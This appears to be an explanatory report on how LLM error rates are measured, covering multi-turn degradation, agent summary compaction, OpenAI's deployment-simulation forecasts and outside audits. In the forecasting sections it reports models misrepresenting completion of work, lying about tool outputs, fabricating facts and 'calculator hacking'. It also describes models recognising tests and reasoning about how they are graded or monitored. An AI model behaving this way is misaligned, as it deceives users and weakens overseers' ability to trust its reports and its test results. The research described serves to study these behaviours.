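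Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. Listing the same pieces in one message lowered performance by only about 5%, so the rewording was not the main problem. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 declined about as much as the others. Much of the loss came from greater variation between attempts at the same task. The gap between a model's best and worst results more than doubled, while its best results declined much less.

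The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on those early answers. In a further test on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91% when the user gave all the information in one message and 59% when the user spread it over several messages. When the user then repeated everything in a final message, it scored 77%. That message contained all the necessary information, so the remaining 14-point gap probably came from the earlier conversation, including the model's wrong answers.

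The tasks mainly involved writing code, database queries and other text from supplied information, so the lost points do not measure false statements about the world. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than lose ability. That would explain the premature answers, but it doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o still fell short after the user had repeated the whole request.

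Newer models lose somewhat less accuracy when a task is split over several turns. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team measured a 33% loss in more recent models, down from 39%, and that some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), splitting tasks over several turns still lowered the average accuracy of eight models by 36 points, but GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were still at least 85% accurate in programming.

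Training can remove most of the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a gradually revealed task as they would to a complete one. On gradually revealed tasks, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their performance on complete instructions.

### How a summary turns a guess into a fact

When a long job produces more text than fits in a model's context, many agent systems replace the older part of the history with a summary, a process called compaction. Suppose a tool returns revenue of $34 million, and the agent notes that one month may be missing. If the summary keeps only the figure, later steps will treat it as settled. This lowers c in the recovery formula, because the agent loses the evidence it would need to repair the error.

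Summarizing an agent's history unavoidably loses some information. *KVMem* (2026) notes that two different histories can produce the same summary, so an agent can't tell from the summary alone which one occurred. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), exact numbers and exceptions are among the first details to disappear. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a new text in a different voice, which can also change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

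Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how much of the content in 667 summaries had a source. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the summaries while working in simulated apps, using the instructions of the agent system OpenClaw. Another model judged whether a tool result or the previous summary supported each entry.

| Part of the summary | Entries | Entries without a source |
|---|---|---|
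| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

An entry without a source can still be true. The user's original instructions did not count as a source, so even an accurate reminder of the user's request could be classed as unsourced. The judging model was also strict, so these rates are upper limits. The low rate for exact identifiers suggests that models usually copy recorded details from a source, while most of the unsupported material is plans and interpretations.

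These entries can still mislead an agent. Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was following a specific entry in a summary. Tool results contradicted 3 of these entries and did not support another 22. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for.

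Agents completed 84.1% of the tasks with their full history and 76.8% with summaries. They also needed more steps with summaries, about 19 instead of 12. The full histories peaked at about 12,500 tokens on average, so the experiment summarized them much earlier than most real systems would. The lower success rate could come from missing details in the summaries as well as unsupported entries.

Memory notes had mixed effects in the data-research benchmark. When Qwen3 Next kept a summary of its work and saw only the most recent rounds in full, its final reports covered fewer of the expected facts about hospital patients (14% instead of 21%) and companies (25% instead of 31%), but slightly more about people with wearable sensors. These figures don't measure how many false findings the reports contained.

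Some systems warn the agent about the summary's limits. Claude Code, for example, tells the agent that the summary may be out of date and gives the location of the full transcript. Min and Chen instead removed every entry that the judging model labeled unsupported. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. But the filter also accepts the previous summary as a source, so a guess that the filter misses once can count as supported in later summaries.

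## Do error rates measured before release hold in real use?

Tests before release predict the direction of large changes between models better than they predict exact rates. In OpenAI's most thorough attempt at forecasting, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The study covered behaviours such as lying about tools. It did not cover ordinary factual errors, for which there is much less public evidence.

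### Rates, directions and rankings

People use test scores to predict a model's exact error rate in real use, whether it will make more or fewer errors than its predecessor, or how several models will rank. The exact rate is the hardest to predict. If every model errs twice as often on real questions as on test questions, the predicted rates are wrong, but the comparison with the predecessor and the ranking are still right.

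In the earlier figures from OpenAI, which were measured with browsing on, gpt-5-thinking got 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims wrong on three public sets of prompts but 4.5% on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. For o3, the model it replaced, the rates were 4.5% to 5.7% and 12.7%. The new model had a lower error rate on both kinds of prompt, but the public prompts understated the rate on typical prompts by a factor of 4.5 to 6.4 for gpt-5-thinking and 2.2 to 2.8 for o3. They also overstated the improvement, which was about sixfold on the public prompts and less than threefold on typical ones.

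A ranking of models is less reliable when the gaps between them are small. On the typical prompts, o3 and GPT-4o were only 0.2 points apart, so a different sample of conversations could easily have reversed their order. A reversal is less likely for GPT-4o and its replacement, gpt-5-main, which were 3.3 points apart.

Even the 4.5% figure for GPT-5 comes from a test with realistic questions. OpenAI published it on the day it released the model, before the public had used it. Only a later measurement on GPT-5's traffic from actual use could confirm it.

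### Why a test and real use can disagree

The simplest reason is that people ask different questions from the ones in the test. Suppose half the questions in a test are obscure, but only 5% of users' questions are. The table shows the error rates of two imaginary models.

| | Everyday questions | Obscure questions | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2.90% |
| New model | 3% | 10% | 6.5% | 3.35% |

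The test greatly overstates both models' error rates. It also makes the new model look much better, because that model improved on obscure questions, even though most users would see slightly more errors with it.

The model may also run differently in tests than in real use. OpenAI ran its launch tests of GPT-6 Astra in a research environment or through its API, and it warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different answers because it uses different system prompts and tools. The published scores are from whichever level of reasoning effort scored best, and users may get a different level. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores describe the version in the API and some other products, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations used a slightly different one. Server faults like Anthropic's in 2025 can also raise the error rate after release without changing the published scores.

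A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Developers worry about this mostly in safety tests, where a model that would misbehave in real use might behave well during the test.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to reduce all three problems by testing new models on real conversations. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

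1. They pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment that resembles ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Another model labels each reply for every tracked misbehaviour, using fixed instructions. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
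5. After release, the same labelling model checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Eleven kinds were harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to work in the background.

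The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. The results therefore provide little evidence about several conditions from earlier sections, such as hundred-page documents and products that run on an outside operator's system prompt.

### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with actual rates for three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which gave 60 pairs. The correlation was 0.91 on a log scale, so the forecasts separated common behaviours from rare ones well. Forecasts that were all exactly half the actual rate would have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

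Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set before the release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered a second set the day before they looked at the outcomes. They made the other forecasts retrospectively. The table shows five of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual, GPT-5.4 | Actual, GPT-5.2 |
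|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339 | 247 | 244 |
| Misrepresented completion of work | 281 | 259 | 256 |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The simulation's most successful forecast was for lying about tools, which covers replies that misstate a tool's output or invent a result. The rate of these replies tripled to about one in 480, and the simulation predicted almost the whole increase. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched the web.

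The simulation's forecasts did not beat the much simpler method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The score measures how surprising the actual counts would be if the forecast were right, so large misses on common behaviours count against it most. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. The simulation at first looked better than the simple method because the researchers had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268.

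For the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8. For the other 9, which changed less, it was closer in only 3. A developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, so the simulation is still useful as a warning, even when its numbers are unreliable.

The simulation also predicted the direction of changes better than OpenAI's usual safety tests, which use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among 13 large changes in harmful content, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times. Three of the usual tests' six failures were ties on extremist content, where they found no violations by either model and so could not detect a change.

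### "Fabricated facts" is not the general error rate

The study's category of fabricated facts includes a reply only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as confidently giving the wrong year for a museum's opening when nothing in the reasoning indicates that the year is wrong.

The rate of 322 per 100,000 replies is about 0.3%. The GPT-5 system card reports major factual errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, about 15 times that rate. The two figures come from different models and graders, but a gap this large fits the idea that most false statements are mistakes the model doesn't detect. Anyone who read 0.3% as GPT-5.4's error rate would therefore greatly overestimate its reliability.

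The label for fabricated facts is also less reliable than the others. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model that assigns this label has lower precision, so a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was half of GPT-5.2's actual rate, but the real rate rose by a fifth. Some of that forecast error could come from the judging model, although the same model labelled both the simulated and the real replies.

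The simulation could in principle forecast ordinary factual errors too. The grader in step 4 would need to check claims against the web, like the one OpenAI used for the GPT-5 system card, instead of reading the model's reasoning. A much smaller sample would be enough, because factual errors are far more common than the behaviours in the study.

### Separating the questions from the environment

A forecast can miss because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't run the model in the same way as ChatGPT does. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied again to conversations from its own traffic. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

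actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ rate in the extra simulation) × (rate in the extra simulation ÷ forecast)

The first ratio holds the model and conversations fixed, so any difference beyond chance comes from the running environment. The second holds the model and environment fixed, so the difference comes from the mix of conversations. Suppose the forecast is 100 cases, the extra simulation finds 80 and the actual number is 240. The environment made the forecast too low by a factor of 3, while the older conversations made it too high by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4.

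For GPT-5.4, most of the largest prediction errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Tool use is also hard to simulate because the results depend on things outside the conversation, such as the current state of a website. Calculator hacking would be especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

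The mix of conversations mattered less, probably because the old and new conversations came from the same product only a few months apart. It could matter much more when a developer adds a new tool or attracts different users, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the method would still work in those cases.

There may be no single true rate to predict. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week during a single release than from one release to the next. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so the variation doesn't come only from users. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which may resemble the next model's traffic more closely.

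Later simulations have been more accurate, at least on a narrower test. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 reply again to its own conversations. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.5 for dishonesty and similar behaviours and 1.2 for harmful content. But the company had changed its methods so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which makes those forecasts much weaker evidence.

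Agents are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 programming tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulating model could use the original run, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. Guessing would give 50%. A convincing run could still contain a wrong tool result, and agents rarely notice such silent failures.

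### Does a model answer differently when it recognises a test?

Models can tell most tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of tests, and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Many of those mistakes involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py".

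A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it answers. In safety tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included remarks about being in a safety test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found no such remarks in tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. The model reasoned about how someone might grade or monitor it at rates of 0.84% to 76% in the tests, compared with an average of 0.12% in real conversations. For all these measures, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

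Williams and colleagues measured how often the model recognised tests and, in safety tests, how much this seemed to affect its decisions. They did not compare the accuracy of its statements when it did and did not recognise a test, so none of this shows that recognising a test changes factual accuracy.

Recognising a benchmark could plausibly raise or lower a model's error rate. The model might guess more often than it would with a user, as GPT-5-mini did when Kalai and colleagues told it that abstaining would earn nothing. The test would then overstate the model's error rate in real use. The model might instead check its answers more carefully during the test, which would then understate that rate.

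Comparing benchmark scores with real conversations can't show whether the setting changes a model's error rate, because the questions differ too. Researchers could ask the same factual questions once as an exam and once in an ordinary chat, and count wrong answers and abstentions separately. They would also have to check whether the model recognised the exam version as a test more often than the chat version, since the change of format could affect its answers for other reasons.

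### Published error rates since GPT-5

OpenAI's later system cards don't provide a continuous record of factual errors in typical conversations. Aigazine reports the figures from the GPT-5.2 card, which come from prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The table also includes the original figures for GPT-5 Thinking (gpt-5-thinking).

| Model | Source of the figures | Claims that are wrong | Responses with a major error |
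|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Between the two cards, GPT-5 Thinking's error rate fell by three quarters per claim but rose by half per response. A change in the model is unlikely to have done both. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divides responses into claims. This change affected the error rate per claim more than the choice among the three models did, so a reader who compared the old 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would greatly overestimate the new model's improvement.

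The comparison within the GPT-5.2 card is more reliable. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than both models. A newer model is therefore not always more accurate, even on the developer's own test.

For some later models, the reported results are relative to an earlier model. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance. That would be true if the error rate fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. The figure supports a prediction that the newer model will make fewer false claims than the older one, but users can't tell from it how often the newer model will make them.

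OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In a later card, OpenAI reported that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on such conversations.

Flagged conversations are not typical, and choosing prompts from them can also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each get 5% of all questions wrong, but partly different ones. If a tester uses only questions that the old model got wrong, the old model will probably repeat many of its errors, while the new one will get some of the questions right. The new model will look better, although the two are equally accurate overall. The cards attribute the flagged conversations to users of "prior models" but don't name those models, so we can't tell how much this affects each comparison.

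OpenAI also published a single figure for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, and changed it within hours of the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the announcement first gave error rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A later version gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original numbers were back. OpenAI told Forlini that the exact version of the model, the surrounding software and the test run shift most evaluations by a few percentage points, which is about as large as Astra's error rate itself.

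Astra led in every version, but its lead changed from about threefold to nearly fivefold and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card hardly describes the benchmark and omits the number of questions. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of the change could be due to chance.

Other developers also change their tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded honestly to 80% of questions with false premises, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made this test harder since its earlier cards, so the two scores can be compared with each other but not with older ones.

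### Journalists test the finished products

Outside audits avoid some of these problems by testing the product that people use. One of the largest came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. DW reports that the journalists asked common news questions, such as what the Ukraine minerals deal is. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* adds that they used the free versions and that the sample contained 2,709 responses.

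The headline result, that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, includes problems such as missing sources and opinions that the assistant presented as fact, so it is not an error rate. The Sofia Globe's *Study* separately reports serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, in 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

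The audit's 20% is the figure most comparable to OpenAI's share of responses with a major error, which was 11.6% for gpt-5-main and 20.6% for GPT-4o. The comparison is still rough because the audit covers four companies' products and only one subject, news. News is difficult because the facts may be newer than the model's training text. An assistant then depends on its search tool and may repeat an old article. Journalists may also judge more strictly than OpenAI's grader.

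The audit tested the products as deployed, with each company's own system prompt and search tool, but journalists chose the questions and there was no matching test from before release. It therefore shows that errors were common in news answers, but not whether the developers' tests had predicted the error rate.

An earlier BBC study from February 2025 used the same method and found significant issues in more than half of the answers. The drop to 45% may mean the products improved, but the later study added many countries and languages, so the questions and judges also changed. The companies have since replaced their 2025 models. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would show how quickly such results go out of date.

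Outsiders can also run a deployment simulation if they have suitable conversations. Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024, and replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so old public conversations are a weak guide to which model is better, even among models from one company.

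### Right once or right every time

An accurate average error rate can still mislead someone who asks similar questions every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered questions that people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form families of four closely related versions.

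The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and different versions of a question, the five models' average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Much of a drop like this occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with each answer, as it does with each step an agent takes. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 89% chance of answering four questions in a row correctly. The single-try score can still be accurate, but the lower score matters more to an operator whose software sends the same kind of request thousands of times and needs every answer to be right.

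Measuring consistency also distinguishes two kinds of model that can have the same average error rate. A model with a 3% error rate might always fail on the same 3% of questions, which an operator can find and avoid. Another might fail on 3% of attempts at any question. The operator can't prevent those errors by avoiding certain questions, but can expose most of them by asking several times and comparing the answers. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, each of the five best models got at least one right answer in every family, so their failures were at least partly of the second kind.

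The exam is a poor guide to how often a model makes false statements in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues at Google chose questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to get them wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols. A model that miscounts mugs in an image may still answer written history questions reliably, and the exam's overall score doesn't separate the two abilities.
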